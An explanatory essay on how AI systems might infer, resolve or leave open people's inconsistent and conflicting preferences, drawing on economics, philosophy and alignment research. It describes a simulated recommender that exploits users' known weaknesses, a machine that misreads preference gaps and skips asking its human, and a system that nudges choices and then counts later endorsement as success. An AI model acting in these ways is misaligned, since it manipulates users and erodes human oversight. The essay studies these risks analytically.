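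In 2009, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a rule that avoids deciding which of a person's choices are mistaken. It ranks A above B only if she never chooses B when A is available, however and whenever she makes the choice. Suppose her choices among four snacks always follow one of these two orders.

| When she chooses | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A week ahead | Apple | Yoghurt | Fresh doughnut | Stale doughnut |
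| On the spot | Fresh doughnut | Stale doughnut | Apple | Yoghurt |

Four snacks make six pairs. The two orders agree that the apple beats the yoghurt and that the fresh doughnut beats the stale one, so the rule ranks those pairs. It leaves the other four unranked, each of which compares a doughnut with something healthy. A machine that followed the rule would not bring her a stale doughnut when it had a fresh one, but it could not use the rule to choose between a doughnut and a healthy snack, which is the only decision she finds difficult.

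The rule does have the advantage of never producing a cycle, even for someone like the collector in the money pump. When she is offered A, B and C together, she has to pick one. If she picks A, she has chosen it while C was available, so the rule doesn't rank C above A, even though she picks C when offered only A and C.

Random slips leave even more pairs unranked. The students in Zurich answered a repeated choice the same way every time in only 42 per cent of cases, so the rule, taken literally, would leave the other 58 per cent unranked even when the wording and timing stayed the same.

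Bernheim and Rangel allow an economist to set aside choices if there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options, as the resident did, which removes some contradictions. With the snacks, an economist could rank all six pairs by setting aside the choices made on the spot, because temptation distorts them. He could also rank them all by setting aside the choices made a week ahead, because that early she underrates how much she will enjoy a doughnut. The two rankings differ on every doughnut, and the rule gives no basis for choosing between them.

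### Is there a rational person inside?

In 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden made a more basic objection to purification, arguing that it treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. A man might choose cake when the cafeteria puts cake at the front of the counter, and fruit when it puts fruit there. With perfect attention, memory, reasoning and self-control, he could work out exactly what the cake would do to his health, but he could not deduce how much to want it. He might notice that he wants cake more when it is in front of him and see no mistake in that. If so, he has no hidden preference between cake and fruit for an economist, or a machine, to recover.

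The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that economists can identify and correct people's mistakes without believing in an inner rational agent. Bernheim and Rangel's rule doesn't depend on that belief either, because it doesn't assume that a person's choices come from a single set of true preferences.

These replies work when a person has a fact wrong. They are less convincing in the cake example, since the man knows what is on the counter and no factual correction would settle what he wants. In cases like his, "without error" tends to mean "without the impulse", and somebody has already decided that the impulse is the error. The view that people construct their preferences when asked also supports the critics.

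In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden instead proposes judging an economic arrangement by the opportunities it gives people to get what they want, whether or not their wants are consistent. A cafeteria that sells both cake and fruit does well by this standard. But the cafeteria, like a recommender system, still has to put something at the front, and his standard gives little guidance about what that should be.

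### Exploiting known weaknesses

A machine has to learn a person's weaknesses before it can try to correct for them, and Gorman and Armstrong warn that it could then exploit those weaknesses. They simulated a recommender that offers each of 150 users one video a day, chosen from 1,000, and scores a point whenever the user watches to the end. Each video has five numbers between 0 and 1 for features people enjoy, such as story and characters, and five more for tricks, such as cliffhangers. Each user has ten matching numbers for what they like and which tricks work on them.

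Let R be the squared distance between the video's enjoyable features and the user's tastes, and T the squared distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses. Then

chance of watching to the end = exp(−R − T)

benefit to the user = 10 − 100 × R,

where a benefit of 0 means that watching is no better or worse than doing something else. A well-aimed trick makes a person more likely to keep watching but adds nothing to the benefit. For example, a video with R = 0.05 and T = 0.6 has a 52 per cent chance of holding her to the end and a benefit of 5. A video with R = 0.12 and T = 0.1 has an 80 per cent chance and a benefit of −2. The recommender will choose the video that leaves her worse off.

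A recommender that knew users' tastes and weaknesses got them to finish about 77 per cent of its videos, with an average benefit of about −2.4. Another recommender with the same knowledge always picked the video the user would prefer. Its users finished only about 46 per cent, but the average benefit was about +3.

Gorman and Armstrong also tested recommenders that were given only half of this information at the start. The one given only people's tastes had to start with videos they liked, and it harmed them less than any other recommender that aimed for completed views. The one given only people's weaknesses started by exploiting those weaknesses, then treated people somewhat better as it learned their tastes. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that giving a machine information about people's irrationalities is more dangerous than giving it information about their values. They recommend teaching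 it values directly, instead of having it learn biases and then deduce values from behaviour.

This advice conflicts with Chan and colleagues' finding that a learner needs a good model of a person's bias to infer her values from her actions. Both points hold for the woman with the doughnut. A learner with an accurate estimate of her present bias can infer that she values her health more than the doughnut. A bakery with the same estimate would send its offer when she can eat the doughnut at once, rather than a week ahead.

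The simulation gives less support for keeping machines ignorant than Gorman and Armstrong suggest. The recommender that started with only people's tastes learned their weaknesses from what they watched, and its users' benefit fell towards −2.4. The recommender that did people the most good knew all their weaknesses, but its goal was to serve their tastes rather than to get videos finished. Whether the others did net harm depends on how much the researchers valued doing something else instead of watching. If every video had been worth 10 points more relative to that alternative, users would have gained on average even from the recommender that used full knowledge of them to get videos finished. They would still have gained more from the one that served their tastes.

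### What AI companies tell their models

Language models could exploit impulses too, for example by flattering people who enjoy praise. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is Anthropic's published description of how it wants its Claude models to behave. It asks them to consider a user's long-term flourishing as well as her immediate desires, and to respect her right to make decisions about her own life. If she wants a bug fixed in a way that the model thinks unwise, the model can voice its concerns but should still try to fix it her way.

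Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* says that it is easy to build technology that serves people's short-term interests to their long-term detriment, and that the company doesn't want Claude to be like this. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, whom people return to because they benefit and not out of compulsion. It should not encourage heavy use or reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would "endorse" it "on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, in which case Claude can supply it. If they have said they want to improve their skills, Claude should take that into account. If they rely on Claude for emotional support, it can give that support while showing that it cares about their having other sources.

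OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a similar document called the Model Spec. The company says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it has revised the document substantially since the first version in 2024. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*, OpenAI trained a newer version of ChatGPT to discourage users from becoming exclusively attached to it, and clinicians helped define what counts as unhealthy attachment. A member of OpenAI's staff writes in *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships* that ChatGPT's default personality should be warm without seeking to form emotional bonds. *OpenAI outlines how it wants ChatGPT to talk to teens* lists further rules for teenage users, including encouraging offline relationships and putting safety ahead of other goals.

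Anthropic wants Claude to serve mainly what the two-selves model calls the reflective self, and OpenAI's rules on attachment also tend to favour that self. These are statements of intention, and Anthropic warns that Claude might not always behave as intended. A user can't easily check whether an answer that keeps her talking also helps her.

### The charge of paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with a person's choices for her own good. Anthropic tries to avoid it, and notes that people generally find paternalism and moralising disrespectful. But a model that applies the test of reflection has to guess what a user would endorse after thinking about it, usually without asking her. Infante and colleagues' objection applies here, because what she endorses might depend on how someone put the question. A critic at Lawfare objects that Anthropic's document treats the autonomous rational agent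 as the basic unit of moral concern, and calls this a distinctively Western choice. People who see a good life mainly as one of family or religious duty may endorse different kinds of reliance.

A commenter on *AI craziness mitigation efforts* argues that requiring Claude to take special care not to let users become attached to it would be hardest on people who have no other relationships. This is a serious objection to a rule that applies to everyone, because advice to spend more time with friends is little help to people without any.

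No design can escape the charge by being neutral, though, because a recommender has to show something first, and one that follows clicks favours impulse. It matters more where the machine gets its idea of what is good for a person. Suppose a woman talks to a chatbot every evening. If she has told it that she wants to see her friends more often, it can remind her without imposing anything. It is being paternalistic if it decides for itself that she ought to go out more, even if it is right. A reminder she can ignore or switch off is also easier to justify than a refusal to talk. OpenAI argues that publishing its rules lets people question how its models treat them. That is an advantage over a secret ranking formula, though most users will probably never read the rules.

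Even a clearly stated and carefully considered judgement may be the wrong one to serve. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck has been helping Jim escape from slavery. He comes to believe this is wrong and sets off to turn Jim in. But when two armed men ask who is on his raft, he feels too much sympathy for Jim and lies to protect him. Huck thinks he has been weak. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett discussed the episode in 1974 as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. A machine built to help people act on their considered judgement would have helped Huck hand Jim over.

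## Should a machine resolve a person's conflicting values or leave them open?

A machine helping someone as torn as Huck could predict what he would decide after more thought and act on the prediction, or it could leave the decision to him. Most conflicts are less dramatic. Suppose Joan, an engineer, is offered a senior post abroad a month after her father has a stroke. She could go alone and pay for carers, take him with her, or stay. She cares about her career, time with her father, and his wish to keep living in his own house.

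### A circle inside one person

The mathematician Kenneth May argued in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954) that people who judge options by several criteria will often have circular preferences. Bar-Hillel and Margalit, in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, describe his experiment, in which 62 college students compared three possible marriage partners.

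| | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| B | Intelligent | Very good looking | Poor |
| C | Fairly intelligent | Good looking | Rich |

Candidate A beats B on intelligence and wealth, B beats C on intelligence and looks, and C beats A on looks and wealth. Seventeen students had circular preferences, and all 17 preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. May concluded that they picked whichever candidate was better on more qualities.

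Slips might account for some of the circles, since the experiment was informal and the choices were hypothetical, but May's explanation is more plausible. Of the other 45 students, 21 ranked the candidates A, B, C, from most to least intelligent. A student with that ranking who slipped only when comparing A with C would produce the circle May found. But A and C are the furthest apart in that ranking, so the noisy-rational model would predict the fewest slips there, and 17 students slipping, against 21 who didn't, would be a very high rate. Still, May's explanation applies to only about a quarter of his students, and he had picked candidates for whom counting qualities leads to a circle. In *Transitive Mate Preferences*, a later experiment with repeated choices between potential partners, people rarely chose in circles.

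Joan's options have the same structure as May's candidates.

| What she values | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her career | Go alone | Take him | Stay |
| Time with her father | Take him | Stay | Go alone |
| His living in his own house | Stay | Go alone | Take him |

If Joan counts the values on each side, going alone beats taking him, taking him beats staying, and staying beats going alone. Bar-Hillel and Margalit note that most people want their choices to be transitive and are disturbed to find that they aren't. Joan could still choose by comparing two options and then comparing the winner with the third, but the result would depend on which two she compared first.

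| She first compares | Winner | Then she compares it with | She ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going alone and taking him | Going alone | Staying | Staying |
| Taking him and staying | Taking him | Going alone | Going alone |
| Staying and going alone | Staying | Taking him | Taking him |

If someone's preferences among three options are circular and she compares them two at a time, the option she leaves out of the first comparison wins. A more cautious rule for preferring one option to another doesn't remove the problem. Bar-Hillel and Margalit point out that someone who prefers an option only when it is ahead on 11 of 12 equally important qualities can still have circular preferences if there are 12 options.

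### Arrow's theorem with values in place of voters

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any procedure could combine several people's rankings into one overall ranking in a reasonable way. Gaertner (2018), in *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem*, lists his conditions, which in plain words are these:

- The overall ranking is complete and transitive.
- The procedure works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
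- If everyone prefers A to B, A ranks above B overall.
- The overall ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, no procedure for combining voters' rankings can meet all five of his conditions. May applied the theorem to a single person by treating that person's criteria as the voters.

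Joan can see the problem if she gives her career more weight. If her career counts for w and the other two values count for 1 each, the circle remains as long as w is below 2, because time with her father and his living at home together still outweigh her career. If w is above 2, her career outweighs both combined, and the overall ranking is the same as her career ranking. If w is exactly 2, staying and going alone tie.

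Joan could instead give each option 3 points for coming first on a value, 2 for second and 1 for third, but then all three options tie at 6. Suppose a recruiter now mentions a slightly worse post in the same foreign city, which ranks just behind going alone for the better post on every value. With four options, Joan awards 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. Going alone for the better post gets 9, staying gets 8, taking her father gets 7, and the worse post gets 6. Adding an offer she would never accept has turned a tie into a win for going alone, which breaks the fourth condition.

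The philosopher Susan Hurley objected that Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to a person's moral values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, she argued that a moral criterion can rank given options in only one way, unlike a voter, who can change her mind. A procedure for weighing Joan's values therefore doesn't have to work for every possible combination of rankings. Hurley's objection is reasonable, but it doesn't remove Joan's circle, which comes from one particular combination.

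Grades work better than rankings because they carry more information. If Joan grades each option as excellent, good, acceptable or poor on each value, she can rank the options by their middle grades, and this method satisfies versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to grades. The options may still tie. For example, May's candidate A could get excellent for intelligence, poor for looks and good for wealth, and all three candidates would then have a middle grade of good.

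The method also requires "good" to mean the same thing for a career as for time with a father. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a result much like Arrow's applies again if voters' standards for awarding grades may differ widely. The same difficulty arises for Joan's values if they share no scale. Gaertner describes a similar dispute about engineers who compare designs by weight, power and cost, so the problem isn't limited to confused or emotional people.

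### What she would want if she knew more

The best-known plan for resolving conflicts between a person's values comes from Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which proposed that a powerful AI should act on what people would want under better conditions. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes his definition of this as what we would wish for if we "knew more, thought faster", were closer to our own ideal of ourselves, and had grown up farther together.

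LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this can work out that Fred really wants box B. In the full proposal, an AI would predict what idealised people would want, repeat the prediction for humanity as a whole, and let the desires that converge determine its utility function.

Yudkowsky intended the plan for humanity, but a machine could try something similar for Joan. It would model a Joan who is rested and knows how well her father is likely to recover and what the new post is like. This goes further than preference purification, which only removes errors, because the imagined Joan is also closer to the person she would like to be.

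Her conflict may disappear if she learns that her father is likely to live independently within six months. A machine that left her values alone out of respect, without finding this out, would serve her badly. Leaving the conflict open may also settle it by default, because she will be staying if the offer expires on Friday without a reply.

But better information need not improve a person's values. Chang (2025), in *Aligning AI with Human Values*, imagines a narcissist called Adam who always puts himself first. We could correct his logic and his factual beliefs, make his attitudes coherent and give him a perfect imagination, and he might still put himself first. If he is happy as he is, it wouldn't help to ask what he would want if he were more like the person he wishes to be. Yudkowsky could reply that Adam's selfishness would drop out when his wishes were compared with everyone else's.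 That may protect other people from Adam, but it gives no reason to trust the extrapolation when a machine serves him alone.

Extrapolating a person's values can also go so far that the result is no longer recognisably theirs. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who wants to hunt well and become chief, with a computer scientist, who wants to know whether a huge random board in a mathematical game would end up empty. A hunter-gatherer who learned enough might come to care about the game, but it would still be odd to give him a computer today and tell him it was what he wanted.

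### One utility function from many partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong argued that behaviour alone cannot reveal what a person wants, but he also proposed a method for working it out using added assumptions. The Future of Life Institute (2019) describes the method as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI does most of the inferring. People supply the definitions, the assumptions and the rules for combining what the AI finds.

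The method starts with partial preferences, which are simple judgements that one thing is better than another, recorded with the person's mental picture of the situation. Some are about outcomes, and others are about the person's own preferences. As *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* explains, the machine sorts them by level and combines the highest level first. It then updates its procedure and repeats this one level down, until it has a single utility function over every possible history of the world.

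Suppose for simplicity that Joan is choosing only between going alone and staying. When she thinks about her father, affection favours staying with a strength of 4 and guilt adds another 3. When she thinks about the post, her love of the work favours going with a strength of 5. The total is 7 to 5 for staying. But Joan also doesn't want to decide out of guilt, which is a preference about her preferences. If the machine applies that preference before adding up the strengths, guilt no longer counts, and going wins by 5 to 4.

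A machine that only recorded a person's choices would miss her inner conflicts. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, argues that a standard utility function handles such conflicts badly, as when a drug addict desires a drug but also desires not to desire it. Such a function also leaves out the reasons for a preference, which people need when circumstances change. American law once held that a landowner owned everything above his land without limit. After aeroplanes were invented, Congress made the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld this because otherwise every long flight would involve countless trespasses. A machine that knew only that landowners preferred unlimited rights could not have judged how much they would really lose from the change.

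Joan's reasons matter too. If she wants the post mainly because the engineering is interesting, the machine might find similar work near her father, but that would not help if she wants it because she has always wanted to live abroad. Armstrong's method at least records what she had in mind, so it has a better chance of finding a solution than a method that only adds up choices.

The machine still needs a way to handle circular preferences. *Toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited* gives the example of someone who thinks that Australia's cities get nicer as you go clockwise along the coast. A full trip around the coast ends at the first city, which would then have to be nicer than itself. A utility function can't represent this, so the machine must weaken or discard part of what the person thinks. It might give Joan's three options the same number, which would hide her preference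 for one option in every pair.

### Does the order of reflection decide the answer?

Joan's comparisons showed that order can decide the outcome when someone considers options two at a time. An idealised Joan could avoid that by looking at all three together. But she also has to learn things, and her reaction may depend on what she learns last.

Suppose she gives a share c of her concern to her career and the rest to her father, and c starts at 50 per cent. A month of caring for him halves c, while a month of trying out the new work moves it halfway to 100 per cent.

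- If she cares for her father first, c falls to 25 per cent and then rises to 62.5, so she goes.
- If she tries the work first, c rises to 75 per cent and then falls to 37.5, so she stays.

She has had the same experiences in both cases. More reflection of this kind would not help, because if she kept alternating, her share would swing between about 67 and 33 per cent for ever.

This result depends on the most recent month having the greatest effect. If Joan gave every month equal weight, she would end up at 50 per cent in either order. The objection is therefore partly about how people actually reflect, and it is weaker for someone who can consider all her experiences equally. But Joan would then be undecided, so the machine still couldn't tell what she wanted.

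Armstrong's rule of starting with the highest level removes some of the arbitrariness, but it doesn't always settle which preference to apply first. Suppose Joan's colleagues taught her to disregard anything she feels out of guilt, and she has resolved, out of guilt towards her father, to disregard what her colleagues taught her. Each preference is about the other, so neither is on a higher level. If the machine applies the rule about guilt first, it discards her resolution, stops counting guilt, and concludes by 5 to 4 that she should go. If it applies the resolution first, it discards the rule about guilt and concludes by 7 to 5 that she should stay.

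A designer could have the machine work through a person's thoughts in many orders and act only on the conclusions it reaches every time. This fits Yudkowsky's plan, which keeps only the desires that converge. If Joan would want her father to have good medical care whatever the order of her thoughts, the machine can arrange it. It can't decide whether she should take the post, because her answer depends on the order. So a careful attempt to resolve all her conflicts may leave some of them open.

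### Options on a par

Whether Joan's conflict has a hidden answer depends partly on how many basic values there are. In philosophy, monism is the view that a single value, such as happiness, explains the value of everything else, and pluralism is the view that there are several independent values. If monism is true, her career and her father's care can be compared on one scale, and either one option is better or they tie, but if pluralism is true, there may be no such scale.

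Researchers who try to align AI with human values rarely discuss whether a machine should resolve a person's conflicting values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in. They chose the papers from work that cited four influential studies, most of them about learning from human preferences or feedback, so their sample probably leaned towards preferences. Even so, researchers who treat values as preferences have often taken a side on this question without saying so.

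The philosopher Ruth Chang holds that two options can be on a par, meaning that neither is better but they are not equal. If the company offers Joan an extra $500 a year and she is no closer to a decision, going and staying were not equal, as with the apple and the orange. But the apple and orange example was about gaps in a person's preferences, and Chang's claim is about the value of the options themselves. On her view, even a perfectly informed Joan who made no mistakes could face a hard choice.

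Chang proposes the Parity Framework, in which a machine handles ordinary cases but brings in a human for genuinely hard ones. For Joan, it could check the facts, correct misunderstandings and drop any option that is clearly worse than another, then leave the choice to her. Chang thinks human values evolve through how people respond to such choices, so Joan's answer would help shape her values as well as reveal them. If she stays, she may be committing herself to being the kind of daughter who stays, and the machine could take this into account next time.

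But Joan may feel the same way whether the options are on a par or she doesn't know enough. The extra $500 doesn't distinguish the two cases, since a small payment also wouldn't settle the choice for someone who was very unsure about her father's recovery. Better information might distinguish them. If she decides easily after talking to his doctor, she had lacked a fact, but if she still can't decide after learning everything relevant, parity is a better explanation, though a critic could always say that she needs to think longer.

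Many gaps in a person's preferences don't need to be filled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who prefers A to B, C, D and E doesn't need to rank the other four. If Joan's employer offered to open an office in her father's town, she could take that job without ever deciding the original question.

### Designing a machine that accepts gaps

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that ignoring gaps in a person's preferences can make a machine less likely to accept human control. They build on the assistance game, in which a machine tries to satisfy preferences that only the human knows. The machine can act at once or defer to the human, who may stop it.

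Suppose the machine is considering accepting the offer on Joan's behalf. It thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that this is worth 10 to her and a 20 per cent chance that it is worth −10. If it accepts without asking, the expected value is

(0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 10) = 6.

If it asks her and she always judges correctly, she will accept in the good case and refuse in the bad one, which gives 0.8 × 10 = 8. So the machine should ask. But if she judges correctly only with probability r, asking is worth

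(r × 8) − ((1 − r) × 2) = 10r − 2,

which is more than 6 only if r is above 80 per cent.

Now suppose that Joan can't rank the options but must answer whenever the machine asks. She may say yes on Monday and no on Thursday. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person forced to choose between options she can't compare will look less than fully rational to the machine. If the machine misreads the gap in Joan's preferences as poor judgement and infers that she is right only half the time, it will assign a value of 3 to asking her and accept the offer without asking.

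They conclude that the machine must allow for incomplete preferences. If Joan can answer that she can't rank the options, her changes of mind are no longer evidence of poor judgement. They also prove that when a person's judgement is imperfect, the machine will remain under her supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about what she wants, rather than relying on a single best guess.

They do want to settle one conflict in advance, by giving an instruction to shut down priority over every other task, however valuable. One can represent each action with a pair of numbers, the first for obeying the instruction and the second for the task. The machine compares the second numbers only if the first are equal, so (1, 0) beats (0, 1,000,000). This breaks the continuity axiom of expected utility theory and gives one criterion the absolute priority that Arrow's last condition rules out. Benavoli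 and colleagues deliberately accept breaking the axiom, and the absolute priority seems reasonable too, since no benefit is meant to outweigh an instruction to stop.

A critic may worry that gaps in a person's rankings leave a machine open to a version of the money pump. Suppose the post abroad comes with free flights home, and Joan can't rank it against staying. A machine acting for her might exchange it for staying. She also can't rank staying against the same post *without* flights, so the machine might then exchange staying for that. She would end up with the post without flights, which she ranks below the one she started with.

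The machine can avoid this by never settling for an option that she ranks below one it has already turned down on her behalf. It would refuse the second exchange because it has already given up the post with flights. The rule protects her from this loss without requiring the machine to rank going against staying. The machine can always follow it if her preferences have gaps but are otherwise transitive. If preferences form a circle, however, the rule can forbid every option. After the collector swaps A for C, the rule forbids her to accept B, because she gave up A, which she prefers to B. It also forbids her to refuse B and keep C, because she prefers B to C.

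The rule makes the machine's choices depend on its history. After giving up the post with flights, the machine acts as if Joan preferred staying to taking the post without flights, though she has no such preference. Some people will find that strange, but it seems a small drawback compared with having to invent a ranking.

### Following the norms of a role

Some researchers want machines to aim at something other than preferences, even incomplete ones. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, argues that preferences leave out much of the meaning of human values, and that a utility function does not allow for the possibility that some values have no common measure. If Joan says that leaving would be disloyal, she is describing her relationship with her father as well as ranking an outcome. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align an AI system with the norms for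 its social role, such as that of an assistant, and have the people affected negotiate those norms.

For Joan, the assistant would act somewhat like a good adviser. It would give her accurate information about the post and about care for stroke patients, mention options she had missed, keep what she told it private and avoid pressuring her. It wouldn't need to know which option had the highest utility. A system that arranged her father's care would have a different role, so it might have to raise his wish to stay at home even if Joan didn't.

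Roles can contain conflicts too. An adviser should be both candid and kind, which may be hard if Joan asks whether her father will feel abandoned. The norms can also be bad. A machine that followed the norms of Huck's town would have helped to return Jim to slavery. Requiring everyone affected to agree to the norms solves this problem in principle, because Jim would never have agreed, but someone has to make sure that people like Jim take part in the negotiation.

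### Choosing what to align with

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things a designer might align a machine with. Suppose Joan types "tell them no" at two in the morning, after her father falls.

| Target | What the machine might do for Joan |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Decline the offer, because she said so |
| Intentions | Work out that she meant "not tonight" and ask the company for more time |
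| Revealed preferences | Accept, because she has put work ahead of visits for years |
| Ideal preferences | Predict what a rested and well-informed Joan would choose, and do that |
| Interests | Choose whatever would make her life go best, even if she objects |
| Values | Judge what she owes her father and what she may fairly keep for herself |

A machine that follows a person's intentions can leave the conflict between her values to her, but one that follows her revealed preferences quietly resolves it by treating her past habits as her answer. Yudkowsky's plan aims at ideal preferences, and Armstrong's comes close to this because it lets her judgements about her own preferences change the result.

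Gabriel prefers principles that combine these targets systematically and are fair enough for people with different moral beliefs to endorse on reflection. He also argues that a machine can't become ethical just by learning from people's existing choices, because people can be mistaken. Such principles might require the machine to check Joan's late-night instruction with her in the morning, and forbid it to endanger her father, whatever she wants. They need not settle whether she should take the post.

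### When the choice changes the person

All six targets are harder to apply if Joan's preferences change while the machine works. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that preferences do change, and that AI systems help to change them. They describe four layers of preferences: immediate wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. Joan might want a night's sleep, intend to finish a project, think of herself as an engineer and value family. Each layer can change at a different rate, and a machine that talks to her every day can influence all four.

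Making the choice may also change what Joan wants. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, and the rejected one less, especially when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. Suppose Joan rates going and staying at 50 each, and that choosing an option raises its rating by 10 and lowers the other's by 10. If the machine nudges her into going, she will later rate going at 60 and staying at 40, and if it nudges her into staying, the ratings will be reversed. The machine could therefore ask her a year later and record a success whichever option it had nudged her towards.

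This is a problem for any plan that judges a resolution by whether the person endorses it afterwards. It also shows that letting her press the button isn't enough to leave her conflict open, because the machine may already have influenced her choice, for example by spending a month showing her photographs of the foreign city and none of her father.

Kanwal and Tran therefore want designers to regulate how machines influence people's preferences as they develop. They want the changes to be coherent, well informed and endorsed on reflection, with limits on manipulation. For Joan, a machine might keep a record of what it had shown her, present each option with equal care, and ask for her view before giving its own. These safeguards would be useful whether or not a designer hoped to resolve her conflict.

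Their broader aim of controlling how human preferences develop is riskier. A machine that could do this well would have more power over Joan than one that only guessed what she wanted, and somebody would have to decide which changes in her count as healthy. She could also fail the requirement that her values stay coherent if she went abroad, flew home every month and never stopped feeling torn, though that may be a sensible response to caring about two things she can't fully have.
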